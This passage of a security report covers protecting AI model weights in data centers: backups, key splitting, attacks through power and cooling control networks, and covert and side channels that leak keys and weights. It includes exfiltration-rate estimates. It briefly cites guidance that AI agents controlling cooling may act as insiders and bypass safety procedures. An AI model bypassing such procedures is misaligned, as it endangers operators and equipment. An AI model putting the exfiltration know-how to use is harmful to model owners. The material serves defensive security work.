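Floods from outside threaten the power equipment first, because switchgear, fuel tanks and pumps are often in basements. When Hurricane Sandy flooded Lower Manhattan in 2012, one data center's fuel pumps stopped, and people carried diesel up the stairs to keep its generators running. Parameters stored on upper floors would survive such a flood but could not be used without power. The basic precaution is to put the backup site outside the first site's flood plain. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites an estimate that 79 percent of 97 data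 center markets face acute risk from flooding, extreme wind, wildfire or other hazards.

### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard struck three AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain with drones. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. AWS said at the time that drones hit two sites in the UAE directly and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The company also reported structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from firefighting.

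The two sites in the UAE were in different availability zones of one region. Separate zones protect well against accidents, as they did when the chillers failed in Northern Virginia two months later, but an attacker can hit several zones on the same day. A storage service that spreads data over three zones to survive the loss of one may stop working when two are down, even if no data is destroyed. According to ServerNews's summary of Uptime Institute's findings on the strikes, distributing work over several sites helps little when several are hit at once.

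Cloud companies keep zones close together because many databases confirm a change only after a second zone has stored it. A signal takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers through optical fiber and back, so a separation of thousands of kilometers would slow every transaction. Model checkpoints don't need zones to be close, because a training run can continue while the copy travels. A developer who relies on neighboring zones for backup therefore accepts the risk that one event could damage both zones, and gains little from the short distance.

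More distance alone would not have been enough in the Gulf. The American Security Project recommends "geographic" redundancy, with sites up to hundreds of miles apart, for the most extreme threats. The UAE and Bahrain are several hundred kilometers apart, and the drones reached both on the same day. When the attacker is a state, whether two sites would be targets in the same conflict matters more than the distance between them. A copy on another continent would not be a target in the same conflict, but it would be subject to another country's laws and within reach of that country's intelligence services.

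Attackers can also destroy data by hacking. Hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed in 2024 to have virtually destroyed a data center that the Russian military and energy companies used. Keeping a backup far from the original does not protect it if an intruder gains an administrator account that can delete both. At least one copy should be on drives or tapes that are not connected to any network.

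### Substations and on-site power

An attack on a substation can stop every data center that the substation serves, though it doesn't harm stored parameters. Two buildings a few kilometers apart may depend on the same substation, or on two substations that get their power through the same transmission line. Before choosing a backup site, a developer should trace both sites' power supplies back to the point where they separate, rather than rely on the distance between the sites.

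Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, but a data center's fuel tanks typically last only a few days. After that the site depends on deliveries, and Donnellan and colleagues note that a grid failure can also disrupt diesel supplies. A power plant on the site would avoid both problems. But Donnellan and colleagues caution that such plants are still new, especially those that data center owners run themselves, so their reliability is not yet known. On-site equipment can also be attacked. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centers.

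A site that only stores backups needs much less power. Ten storage racks use about 100 kilowatts, which one ordinary generator can supply for weeks if it is refueled. Offline copies need power only for locks, alarms and climate control.

### More copies, more thefts

All of this favors keeping several copies in different places, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of being lost and a 1 percent chance of being stolen over some period, and all these events are independent. With n copies, the chance of losing every one is 0.01ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

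| Copies | Chance of losing all | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.99% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 2.97% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.90% |

Whether another copy is worthwhile depends on how bad loss and theft would each be. Going from one copy to two lowers the chance of loss by 0.99 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by the same amount, so if the two were equally bad, the second copy would bring no net benefit. A third copy raises the chance of theft by 99 times as much as it lowers the chance of loss, so it makes sense only if losing the model would be more than 99 times as bad as having it stolen. For most developers theft is probably worse than loss, since they can train a lost model again but cannot take back a stolen one.

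Assuming that copies are lost independently makes them look safer than they are. In Strasbourg, one fire could destroy an original and its backups together, and a shared cause like this can make the real chance of loss far higher than one in a million. Thefts may also be linked, because someone who learns how to get into one storage site may be able to get into the others.

### Splitting the key

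If the copies are encrypted, a thief needs both a copy and the key. If the chance that someone steals at least one of three copies is 2.97 percent, and the chance that someone steals the key is an independent 1 percent, the chance of a leak is about 0.03 percent. But if there is only one copy of the key, with a 1 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing the model is back to about 1 percent, however many encrypted copies exist. Making more copies of the key reduces that risk but makes theft of the key more likely, the same trade-off as with copies of the model.

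A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 largely avoids it. The developer divides the key into n shares so that any k of them can reconstruct it, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. For k = 2, the developer draws a sloping line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each custodian one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A single point could belong to a line that crosses the axis at any height, so its holder learns nothing about the key. For k = 3 the developer uses a parabola, and in general a curve of degree k − 1. Real systems use a form of arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, which makes the secrecy exact.

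The table shows what happens with five custodians if each share has a 1 percent chance of loss and a 1 percent chance of theft.

| Shares needed | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft of the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.1% | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 of 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |

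If the developer keeps three encrypted copies and splits the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, the chance of losing the model is about 1 in 92,000, nearly always because the key is lost. The chance that a thief gets both a copy and the key is about 1 in 3.4 million. Both risks are far lower than with a single unencrypted copy. A developer who fears theft more than loss could require four of the five shares.

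The calculation again assumes that failures are independent. Five custodians who work in the same building could lose their shares in one fire, so the shares need separate locations, just as the copies do. The figures also apply only to backups, since an intruder who gets at the parameters of a running model needs no shares. A stolen encrypted copy remains a risk for years because the thief can decrypt it if the key leaks later, even if the developer has since changed the key on its own copies.

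In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to enforce joint approval. One is cryptographic split knowledge, as in Shamir's method. The other is an approval workflow, in which a system holds the complete key and acts only when several people agree, as in the release of keys to restarted servers. The two look alike in daily use, but if a fire destroys the only hardware module that holds the complete key, the custodians' approvals cannot recover it, whereas shares kept in five other places would survive. An operator who uses approvals for everyday restarts therefore still needs either a second module at another site or a set of shares for emergencies.

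### Backups under the SL5 draft

Two of the draft's rules affect backups. Systems that handle a protected model's parameters must be in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the network with very little software, and each enclave must be in a single facility. The draft also limits how much data can leave an enclave over the network, so that nobody can extract a whole model that way even if other defenses fail. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media.

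An ordinary network backup is the kind of transfer this limit is meant to stop. If the limit were one megabyte per second, a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days to send. Copying to drives is the practical alternative. A 14-terabyte checkpoint fits on one large hard disk, though writing it at 250 megabytes per second takes more than 15 hours. Spreading it over several flash drives cuts this to under an hour.

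Physical transport makes the off-site copy older. If a courier leaves once a day and the journey takes six hours, the newest copy at the other site is between 6 and 30 hours old, or 18 on average. If the training site burned down, a run on 100,000 accelerators would lose about 1.8 million accelerator-hours of work on top of the hardware. That is about 1.4 percent of a 54-day run, which seems acceptable in exchange for a copy that no hacker can reach through a network. Thiergart and colleagues worry more about training spread over several sites, which has to exchange data constantly and may be infeasible under this rule.

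A drive lost in transit exposes nothing if the encryption holds and the key travels separately. It is better not to move the key at all, which is possible when custodians near the other site already have their shares of it. Staff should still number and seal every drive and record who has it, because otherwise a drive could go missing unnoticed and leave another copy in the wrong hands.

Thiergart and colleagues name availability as an objective, but their draft contains no controls from NIST's contingency planning family, which covers backups and alternate sites. The draft is limited to requirements that take years to prepare, and they expect operators to also adopt most controls from existing high-security standards, so the omission isn't a decision against backups. It still matters, because a second enclave also takes years to prepare, since it needs its own secure building, approved accelerators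 and vetted staff. Without one, a developer whose only enclave burned down would have intact backups but nowhere permitted to run them.

Operators can confirm that an encrypted backup is intact by checking its signature, without the decryption key. But they need a full rehearsal, in which the custodians combine their shares and the second enclave loads the model, to find out whether a share is missing or the software can no longer read the old format.

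## Control networks of power and cooling equipment as a route to the servers

An intruder who breaks into the computers that control a data center's power and cooling equipment could harm a model by stopping the power or cooling, which has the same effects as an ordinary failure. The intruder could also move from the equipment's network to the servers and copy or alter the model's parameters. Researchers have found many flaws that would let an intruder stop the equipment. Intruders have made similar moves between networks at other kinds of companies, but there is no widely reported case of anyone reaching a model's parameters through a pump controller or a UPS.

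### The layers of a plant network

A plant network usually has several layers, from the machines themselves up to the software that managers use.

- Sensors measure temperature, pressure, flow and voltage, and actuators move the valves and breakers.
- Controllers, which are small industrial computers, read the sensors and operate the actuators.
- Supervisory systems let staff watch the readings and change settings. A building management system (BMS) covers cooling, ventilation and fire protection, and an electrical power management system covers the power equipment.
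- Support servers keep an archive of readings and a directory of user accounts. Furious Warrior, a newsletter on industrial security, places both just above the supervisory systems.
- Data center infrastructure management (DCIM) software combines plant readings with information about the servers, for example to find a rack with spare power and cooling. Uptime Institute (2025) warns that DCIM falls between the IT and facilities departments, so it can be unclear who is responsible for its security.

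Two common devices are closer to the servers than other power and cooling equipment. Many UPS units have a network card that reports the state of the batteries and accepts commands. Many racks have power distribution units (PDUs), which work like large power strips with outlets that an administrator can switch on and off remotely.

Equipment makers and maintenance companies often have access too. According to Uptime Institute's *OT security* (2025), many plant systems rely on web consoles and internet connections for remote management, support and updates. Many operators still use equipment a decade old or more, built before designers expected cyberattacks.

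*State of CPS Security*, a report by the security company Claroty on cyber-physical systems (CPS), analyzed more than 750,000 devices in some of the world's largest data centers. It found that 83 percent of the OT devices used Modbus, an old protocol that neither encrypts messages nor checks who sent them. A controller that relies on Modbus alone will act on a valid command from any machine that can reach it, so operators have to control who can reach it.

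### Where the plant meets the servers

Many operators try to isolate plant networks from the servers with an air gap, meaning no connection between them. Uptime Institute says in *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) that true physical gaps are rare outside military and similar settings. Staff cross the supposed gap with USB drives, software interfaces and remote-access portals. Five kinds of connection matter most for the security of the model parameters.

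Shared user accounts are the least visible link between the power and cooling equipment and the servers. If both use the same account directory, someone who takes over the directory controls both, even if no cable directly joins the two networks. An administrator who uses one password or one laptop for both creates a similar link.

The second route is data center infrastructure management (DCIM) software. It needs access to power and cooling equipment and often to servers, so the machine that runs it may store passwords for both.

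The third is shutdown software. When its batteries run low, a UPS can signal the servers to shut down cleanly. The program that receives this signal needs permission to shut down a server, and in some installations it stores an administrator's password for a whole group of machines.

The fourth is the management network, which connects the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on the server boards. Operators may put rack PDUs and coolant distribution units (CDUs) on the same network, since staff manage all of them remotely. A flaw in one PDU could then let an intruder reach every BMC on that network. Guo and Tomlinson list known BMC weaknesses that include leaked passwords, insecure interfaces that allow full remote access, and ways to move from the BMC to the server itself. If an intruder uses a BMC to alter the server's startup software, the change can survive reinstalling the operating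 system or replacing the drive, so removing it may require replacing or reprogramming chips on the board.

Liquid cooling adds a fifth connection, because the racks and the plant have to exchange signals.

| Signal | Direction | What a false signal could do |
|---|---|---|
| Leak alarm | Either way | Close a valve or shut down a rack |
| Coolant temperature and flow | Plant to servers | Slow the chips, or hide a cooling failure |
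| Power limit | Plant to servers | Slow the job, or let it overload the backup supply |
| Power draw and chip temperature | Servers to plant | Make the cooling too weak or too strong |

False signals of this kind disrupt a job but do not expose the parameters, whose risk depends on how the signals travel. A leak alarm can use a pair of wires and a contact that is either open or closed, which cannot carry software into a server. If the contact can change once a second, an intruder who controlled it would need about 500,000 years to send out a 2-terabyte model, but only about four minutes to send a 256-bit key. A network cable that carries the same alarm can also carry almost any other data, including software and the parameters.

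### Stopping power or cooling from a distance

Security companies have repeatedly found serious flaws in power equipment. In 2022, Armis reported three flaws in Smart-UPS units from APC, a brand of Schneider Electric. An attacker could have taken control of a unit remotely and cut the power to everything it served. In a laboratory, Armis made a unit overheat until it smoked. Schneider Electric released updates, and Armis also advised owners to change the network card's default password and restrict access to the card. These are mostly small units for a rack or a server room, so the finding does not show that the multi-megawatt systems in large data centers have the same flaws.

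In 2023, Trellix reported four flaws in CyberPower's power management software and five in a remotely controlled power unit from Dataprobe. An attacker could have switched off connected equipment or used either product as a foothold in the wider network. Both makers released fixes, and Trellix knew of no attacks that had used the flaws.

More recent findings concern products made for data centers. Claroty described two critical flaws in the network cards of Vertiv's UPS units and a chain of severe flaws in Trane's Tracer SC+, a widely used cooling and ventilation controller. SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* reports that the researchers showed how attackers could use the flaws to cause disruption remotely. Vertiv released corrected software before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published an advisory in 2025. CISA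 told operators to make sure nobody can reach control equipment from the internet.

CISA's advisory rates one of the Vertiv flaws 9.3 out of 10 because an attacker could exploit it over a network without a password or any action by staff. In the separate part of the rating for harm to other systems, the advisory lists none. Yet a UPS with a hijacked network card could leave a whole row of servers without power. An operator who ranks repairs by the published score alone may therefore underestimate flaws in power equipment.

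A software fix helps only after staff install it. Claroty found outdated software on 23 percent of the UPS units and 59 percent of the power monitoring devices in its sample. Operators have some reason to delay updates, since mistakes during UPS maintenance are a common cause of outages.

Few of the devices are directly reachable from the internet. Claroty also counted devices "one hop" away, which communicate with another system that has risky connections to the internet.

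| Devices | Number | Directly exposed | One hop away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 20% |
| Rack power units (PDUs) | 6,486 | 14 | 41% |
| Cooling and ventilation | 3,695 | 1 | 33% |
| Building management | 39,335 | 266 | 14% |
| All power, cooling and building equipment | 174,577 | 993 | 18% |

These figures measure potential access, since a path of one hop may still pass through a well-defended machine. Claroty sells protection for such equipment, so it has an interest in large numbers. The count also covers only the path from the internet to this equipment, and doesn't show how many of the devices can reach a server.

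Attacks on cooling controls do happen. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperatures, forcing the stores to throw away food. Claroty cites a claim by Killnet, a Russian hacker group, that it gained access to 120,000 UPS devices on 6,000 networks in April 2026, though Killnet benefits from exaggerating such numbers.

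In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Security Survey 2025* (2025), fewer than one in ten data center operators reported trouble with OT or connected devices in the past three years, the lowest share for any of the seven kinds of cybersecurity problem in the survey. The true share could be higher, because an operator who doesn't monitor the plant network may mistake an attack for a faulty controller.

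Spare equipment offers less protection against an attack than against a breakdown. If all eight CDUs in a hall run the same software, an attacker can use one flaw to stop all eight, including the two spares. Claroty warns that redundant hardware may make operators feel safe even though it has the same weaknesses as the equipment it backs up. Buying the spares from a second manufacturer reduces this risk, although staff then have two systems to learn and update.

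### From the plant to the parameters

The usual example of an intrusion through building equipment is the theft of payment data from Target, an American retail chain, in late 2013. The attackers stole login details from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor, and used them to enter Target's network. They then installed software on the payment terminals that copied about 40 million card numbers. Staff of a US Senate committee concluded in 2014 that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems and had missed several automatic warnings.

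The attackers do not appear to have touched any cooling equipment. Fazio said it used its connection to Target only for billing, contracts and project management, and did not monitor or control Target's refrigeration remotely. The case therefore shows the danger of giving a contractor a login on a poorly segmented network, but not that an attacker can get from a chiller to a database.

For an AI data center, that lesson may matter more than flaws in the chillers. Cooling and electrical contractors need accounts for work orders and invoices, and some also need remote access to their machines. In Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, a third of the operators said the main cause of their most damaging cyberattack was phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. A small contractor may have less protection against phishing than an AI developer.

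An intruder in the plant network would still face several obstacles that Target's attackers did not. The intruder needs a system that both networks trust, and then a server that can obtain the key or read the unencrypted parameters. Controlling the server's operating system or BMC is not enough if the accelerators isolate their memory from the server, as Thiergart and colleagues propose in their draft SL5 standard. The intruder must also get the parameters out, and a trillion-parameter model takes up about 180 times as much space as the roughly 11 gigabytes that Target's attackers reportedly removed.

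Attackers could also use the plant network to send stolen data out of the data center. Developers may monitor and limit outgoing traffic on their main internet connection, but a chiller manufacturer's maintenance modem may bypass these controls. At 10 megabits per second, such a modem could transmit a 2-terabyte model in about 19 days. Connecting the modem only during repairs and logging how much data passes through it would largely prevent the theft of a model this way, but not of a cryptographic key, which is far smaller.

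Attackers can tamper with power or cooling systems before installation. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists this among the attack methods that defenders neglect.

### Automated cooling needs data from the servers

AI workloads make strict separation harder because their heat output changes quickly. A conventional CDU reacts to the temperature of the coolant, which rises only after the chips have become hotter. Software that receives data on the chips' activity can increase the cooling earlier.

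Phaidra, which makes AI software for cooling, tested AI control of coolant distribution units (CDUs) in a pilot with CoreWeave, NVIDIA and Applied Digital. Uptime Institute reports that the pilot reduced temperature spikes in clusters of NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators by 75 to 80 percent. The cooling responded in under 10 seconds, compared with three to five minutes under the CDU's own control. If the AI system fails, the CDU returns to its default control, so the chips may run hotter or slower for a while but do not lose cooling.

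This kind of control requires the software to receive readings from the racks and send new settings to the CDU. Uptime Institute expects the racks and the CDU's controller to need a constant two-way connection. The software also sends data to a cloud service, and its makers plan to connect it to building and power management systems. It therefore creates a new connection between the servers and the plant, and it has permission to change how the plant runs.

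The control software can also make mistakes without any intruder. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the American agency CISA and Australia's ASD's ACSC, warns that a model of a physical process can become less accurate over time and that AI may bypass safety procedures. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among the possible insiders in a data center because such agents act autonomously. An agent that controls the cooling should have the same restrictions as an employee with that control.

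### Filters and separate accounts

The weakest useful form of separation is to divide the network into segments with a firewall between them. The firewall allows only listed connections, for example from the DCIM server to the power meters. Automated cooling works well with this arrangement because the operator can add the connections it needs. But each allowed connection is a possible path for an intruder, and live data requires connections that stay open around the clock. Firewalls also have flaws, and their lists of allowed connections tend to grow over the years.

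Network segments should group devices by what they can do. Rack PDUs, CDUs and UPS cards belong on a different segment from the BMCs, even if the same staff look after all of them. The firewall can also restrict which commands pass, so that the DCIM server can read a pump's speed but not change it.

Separate accounts and administrators for the power and cooling plant add protection that a firewall alone does not offer. The plant has its own directory, passwords and administrators' laptops, none of which work on the servers, so an intruder who captures everything in the plant's directory has no valid login for a server. The cooling software has its own account, which can only read certain values and change certain settings. This separation is somewhat less convenient and takes extra staff time. It does not stop an intruder who uses a software flaw instead of a password.

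Zero trust is a stricter version of the same approach that verifies the source of every request, even inside the network. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that on October 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, published advice for applying zero trust to plant equipment. The agency acknowledges that old equipment may not support these checks. A controller that uses plain Modbus can't verify requests, so the operator has to put a newer device in front of it to verify them.

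### Gateways that pass data one way

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is physically able to carry data in only one direction. In a typical design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has a detector, with no fiber leading back. Ordinary network software expects a confirmation for each message, so a program on each side has to imitate the other end of the connection. The sender can repeat each message in case one gets lost. This works well for temperature and power readings, because a new reading soon replaces a missing one.

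Operators usually install a data diode so that readings can leave the plant network but commands cannot enter it. If the receiver is on the servers' network, the diode also protects the parameters, because an intruder on the plant network cannot get data back through it. The intruder could still send false readings or try to exploit a flaw in the program that receives them, so that program should accept only numbers of a fixed length within a plausible range.

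Some automation works with such a diode. Uptime Institute describes a global data center company that is exploring diodes to see where it has spare power and cooling, so that it can move GPU work there. The readings leave the plant, and the company then acts on the servers. Automated cooling, however, has to send commands to the plant, and a diode that only lets readings out blocks them.

One solution is to run the cooling software inside the plant network and send it server data through a diode that points the other way, from the servers to the plant. The servers then receive nothing through the diode, and the software can still adjust the pumps within seconds. However, this creates a path out of the area that holds the parameters. If 100,000 accelerators each send ten 2-byte readings a second, the diode carries 2 megabytes a second, enough to copy out a 2-terabyte model in less than 12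 days. An intruder who could alter only the last bit of each reading would need about six months.

Sending less data reduces this risk. If each rack sends one 2-byte reading per second, 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72 would take about 23 years to send out the model, even if an intruder controlled every bit. A single rack could still send a 256-bit key in 16 seconds, so the programs that produce the readings should run where they cannot read any keys.

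Instead of a network link to the servers, the cooling software can use a power meter on the rack's supply, which is part of the plant's own equipment. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so the meter shows how much cooling the rack will need, and does so before the coolant warms up. Without the link, the software lacks only the chip temperatures and advance notice of the next job. The power draw can still leak information about the computation.

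Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard gives operators a reason to prefer the meter to a networked link to the servers. The draft requires any system with network access to protected information to be inside a Red Zone, the most restricted part of the building, so a networked link could bring the CDU's controls into that zone. The draft also bans wireless devices there, which rules out many cheap temperature and leak sensors. External data must wait in a separate staging area until it passes an automatic check for harmful content. If readings from a plant outside the Red Zone count as external data, that check must finish within a few seconds for automated cooling to work.

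RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 design for data centers that would only run finished models. One-way links are central to the design, which divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses diodes to control the direction of data. It also relies on mathematical proofs that the rules for communication between the parts work as intended. RAND says such facilities can be built today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 unattainable.

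This confidence applies to a narrow kind of facility. RAND's design accepts limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software suits one-way links because the designers know in advance which messages have to cross. A training site, where researchers constantly change their code and jobs start and stop, would find such rules harder to follow. It would also benefit more from automated cooling, because training causes power swings.

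### Limits that nobody can change over a network

Separation reduces the chance that an intruder reaches the controls. If one does, hard-wired safety limits reduce the damage. These limits use simple devices, such as a thermostat connected to a relay, that no network message can alter. For example, a relay can switch the building's water pumps to full speed when the coolant reaches a set temperature, regardless of the controller's commands.

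Suppose the coolant normally arrives at 40 °C and the chips can tolerate 55 °C. If an intruder stops the building's pumps, the 130-kilowatt rack with 100 kg of water in its loop warms by 0.31 °C per second. A relay set to 48 °C acts after about 26 seconds, which leaves about 22 seconds for the water to start flowing again. A relay set to 54 °C would leave only three seconds, which is probably too little time for the pumps to reach full speed.

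Hard-wired limits suit automated cooling better than one-way gateways do, because they let the software choose any setting within the safe range. The operator loses a little efficiency at the edges of that range. A limit set only in the controller's software is weaker, because an intruder who takes over the controller can remove it.

Some limits protect the equipment but disrupt the training run, such as the automatic shutdown of an overheated chip. An intruder could trigger this shutdown in the accelerators by letting the coolant warm up. The relay on the pumps therefore has to act well before the chips reach their shutdown temperature.

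In manual operation, staff control the plant without the network. They switch a pump or breaker to local control and set it by hand, as staff did with the water pumps at Google's Dutch data center. A remote attacker cannot override a switch that physically disconnects the controller. However, staff are too slow to protect a liquid-cooled rack, so manual control can restore the cooling but will rarely save the running job.

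Manual control also brings back human error, as in CyrusOne's cooling failure in Illinois. A reasonable arrangement is to run the plant automatically, fall back to the CDU's own control when the AI software fails, and use manual control when staff no longer trust the controllers. Staff need to practice manual control regularly, because a crew used to automatic control may not know which pumps to start first.

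### Guidance still in preparation

There is still no official guidance for the control networks of power and cooling equipment in AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson's draft of NIST SP 800-239 leaves these networks to a separate effort, along with the security of the building, the supply chain and the staff. The draft was open for public comment until September 25, 2026.

That work has begun. The program for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) includes a discussion group on facilities and OT, and a talk by Soumyendu Sarkar of the computer maker HPE on letting AI manage computing, liquid cooling and energy together. NIST doesn't appear to have published any guidance from this effort yet.

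NIST is also revising its general guide to OT security. The *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes more advice on building automation, AI and zero trust, and the comment period ended in February. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that, until new guidance appears, developers and operators either treat AI sites like traditional data centers or improvise their own rules.

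## Information that leaks through power lines, heat and sound

Anyone who measures a computer's power draw, heat or noise may learn something about its work, and malicious software can vary them to send data out of a building. Most of these signals are far too slow to carry a large model, but a cryptographic key is short enough for even a weak signal to carry in seconds or minutes.

### Why power draw depends on the work

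A processor represents each bit as a voltage in a circuit. Changing a bit takes a small amount of energy, and keeping it the same takes much less. Overwriting 00000000 with 00000001 changes one bit, while overwriting it with 11111111 changes eight. The chip's power draw therefore depends on the data as well as the instructions.

A single change is invisible among billions of others, but if the chip repeats a calculation thousands of times, the random variation averages out and a pattern that depends on the secret data can remain. Researchers have recovered cryptographic keys from such patterns since the 1990s.

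Changing currents in a chip also produce magnetic fields and radio waves that spread beyond it, and some of the variation in current passes through the server's power supply into the cable. According to Crypto Museum, Bell Labs engineers discovered such leaks by accident in 1943, when an oscilloscope some distance from a cipher machine showed spikes that revealed the text. TEMPEST, the US government's program against these leaks, covers sound, ground vibration and light as well as radio and power lines.

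### Side channels and covert channels

Wolf (2025) defines a side channel as a medium that unintentionally carries information about the state of a computer. The observer can only measure what leaks. In a covert channel, software already on the computer deliberately sends data, for example by computing heavily for a moment to signal a 1 and pausing to signal a 0.

Covert channels and side channels need different defenses. A covert channel can send only what the malicious software can read, so a key that never leaves a hardware security module (HSM) is safe from it. The module's own power draw could still reveal the key through a side channel.

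### Signals on the power line

In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) measured a covert channel through ordinary power lines. Their software varied a computer's workload, and a sensor clamped around the cable picked up the resulting changes in current.

| Computer | Place of measurement | Bits per second | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop PC | Its own power cable | 1,000 | None |
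| Server | Its own power cable | 100 | None |
| Server | Its own power cable | 500 | 26% |
| Desktop PC | The building's main panel | 3 | None |
| Desktop PC | The building's main panel | 10 | 4.2% |

The best-known figure, 1,000 bits per second, is for a desktop PC. The server, which is more like data center equipment, reached 100 bits per second without errors.

Electrical noise from other equipment limited the rate at the panel more than distance did. Indoor wiring weakens these signals by only about 10 decibels, to a tenth of their power, over a kilometer. In the experiment, the panel served a laboratory with several PCs, network equipment, lights and a TV. A panel in a data center may serve hundreds of servers, which would probably add much more noise. Heavy calculation on the same computer also caused many more errors, and AI servers calculate heavily most of the time.

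On the other hand, a rack of accelerators can vary its power by many kilowatts, while the desktop PC had a 300-watt power supply. Bit2Watt, a paper from Zhejiang University, claims that a cloud customer with ordinary GPU access can make a data center's power draw rise and fall fast enough to threaten the grid, according to a July 2026 report in The Hacker News. Anyone with a meter on the site's supply could see swings that large. Guri and colleagues did not test accelerators, so their rates are only a rough guide to how fast an AI cluster could send data.

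### Heat, sound and magnetic fields

Heat makes a very slow covert channel because objects take time to warm and cool. In 2015, Guri's group sent up to 8 bits per hour between two computers no more than 40 centimeters apart. Sending a 256-bit key at 8 bits per hour would take 32 hours.

Sound can carry data faster than heat. Guri and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which laptops 19 meters apart exchanged 20 bits per second through their speakers and microphones. Servers have no speakers, but software can also send signals through fans and hard disks. IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* adds that fans and disks can reveal patterns in a computer's work even when no software is using them to send signals.

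Sound can also reveal keys. In 2013, Genkin, Shamir and Tromer recovered a 4,096-bit encryption key within an hour from the faint noise of a laptop's electronics, using either a phone next to the laptop or a better microphone 4 meters away. The encryption program's developers then changed it to prevent the attack. A data hall is much louder than a laboratory, but an attacker might be able to leave a microphone very close to a server.

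Low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the AI safety research institute MIRI, cites a data rate of 40 bits per second through such a cage at 1.5 meters. At that rate, transmitting an encryption key would take about six seconds.

Companies that share a data center can also learn about each other's power use. Islam, Ren and Wierman (2017), in *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, found that recirculating hot air leaks this information. Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, found a similar leak in the voltage of the shared supply. Either leak helps an attacker time extra load to exceed the site's capacity, which is possible because operators typically sell more capacity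 than the site has. These attacks threaten availability rather than secrecy, and a developer with its own building avoids them. Guo and Tomlinson list them among the risks of sharing an AI data center.

### What accelerators reveal about a model

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered model parameters from a GPU's electromagnetic signals. They placed a probe at the exposed chip of a small NVIDIA computer and extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. This took on the order of 100,000 recordings, compared with millions in earlier work. They chose the network's inputs to make the task easier.

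A trillion-parameter model has about 3.5 billion times as many weights, spread over many chips under metal cold plates. An attacker who removed the cooling to place a probe would risk overheating the chip and shutting it down.

The team also studied leaks from farther away, using a gaming GPU running a language model with about one billion parameters. An antenna picked up the GPU's signals from 25 centimeters away, and from a meter away through glass. Statistical tests found that the signals depended on the model's weights. Such tests show that information leaks, but not that an attacker can read the weights. The team estimated that finding a single 16-bit weight could take up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) guesses, and an attacker would have to repeat this for every weight.

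A model's design is easier to obtain than its parameters. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues inferred details such as the number of layers and attention heads (parallel units that relate parts of the input to each other) from GPU power and temperature readings that an ordinary user could access without physical contact. They used these details to create inputs that fooled the models more than 93 percent of the time on average. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes a related leak in which a customer sharing a GPU infers the types and order of a model's layers from delays as the GPU switches between tasks.

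Operators can close the first of these leaks cheaply by denying ordinary users access to detailed power and temperature readings. The owner still needs the readings to manage cooling and monitor the hardware for faults. In a thesis on neural networks that run on reprogrammable chips, Meyers (2026) shows that the same variation in power that leaks information also helps with fault monitoring.

None of these experiments involved a data center's most advanced accelerators. IAPS believes AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels and notes that secret chip designs make this hard for independent researchers to check. The lack of published attacks on these chips is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

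### Why keys are the main concern

A 2-terabyte (TB) model contains 16 trillion bits. Sending it at 1,000 bits per second would take about 507 years, while sending a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second. The table compares several covert channels, including faster ones from MIRI's survey. The channels in the last two rows require hidden transmitters; the others need only malicious software and a receiver.

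| Channel | Bits per second | 2 TB model | 100-kilobyte design file | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat between neighboring computers | 0.002 | 228 million years | 11 years | 32 hours |
| PC, at the building's panel | 10 | 50,700 years | 22 hours | 26 seconds |
| Server, at its own cable | 100 | 5,070 years | 2.2 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| PC, at its own cable | 1,000 | 507 years | 13 minutes | 0.26 seconds |
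| Radio from memory chips, through a concrete wall | 100,000 | 5 years | 8 seconds | Milliseconds |
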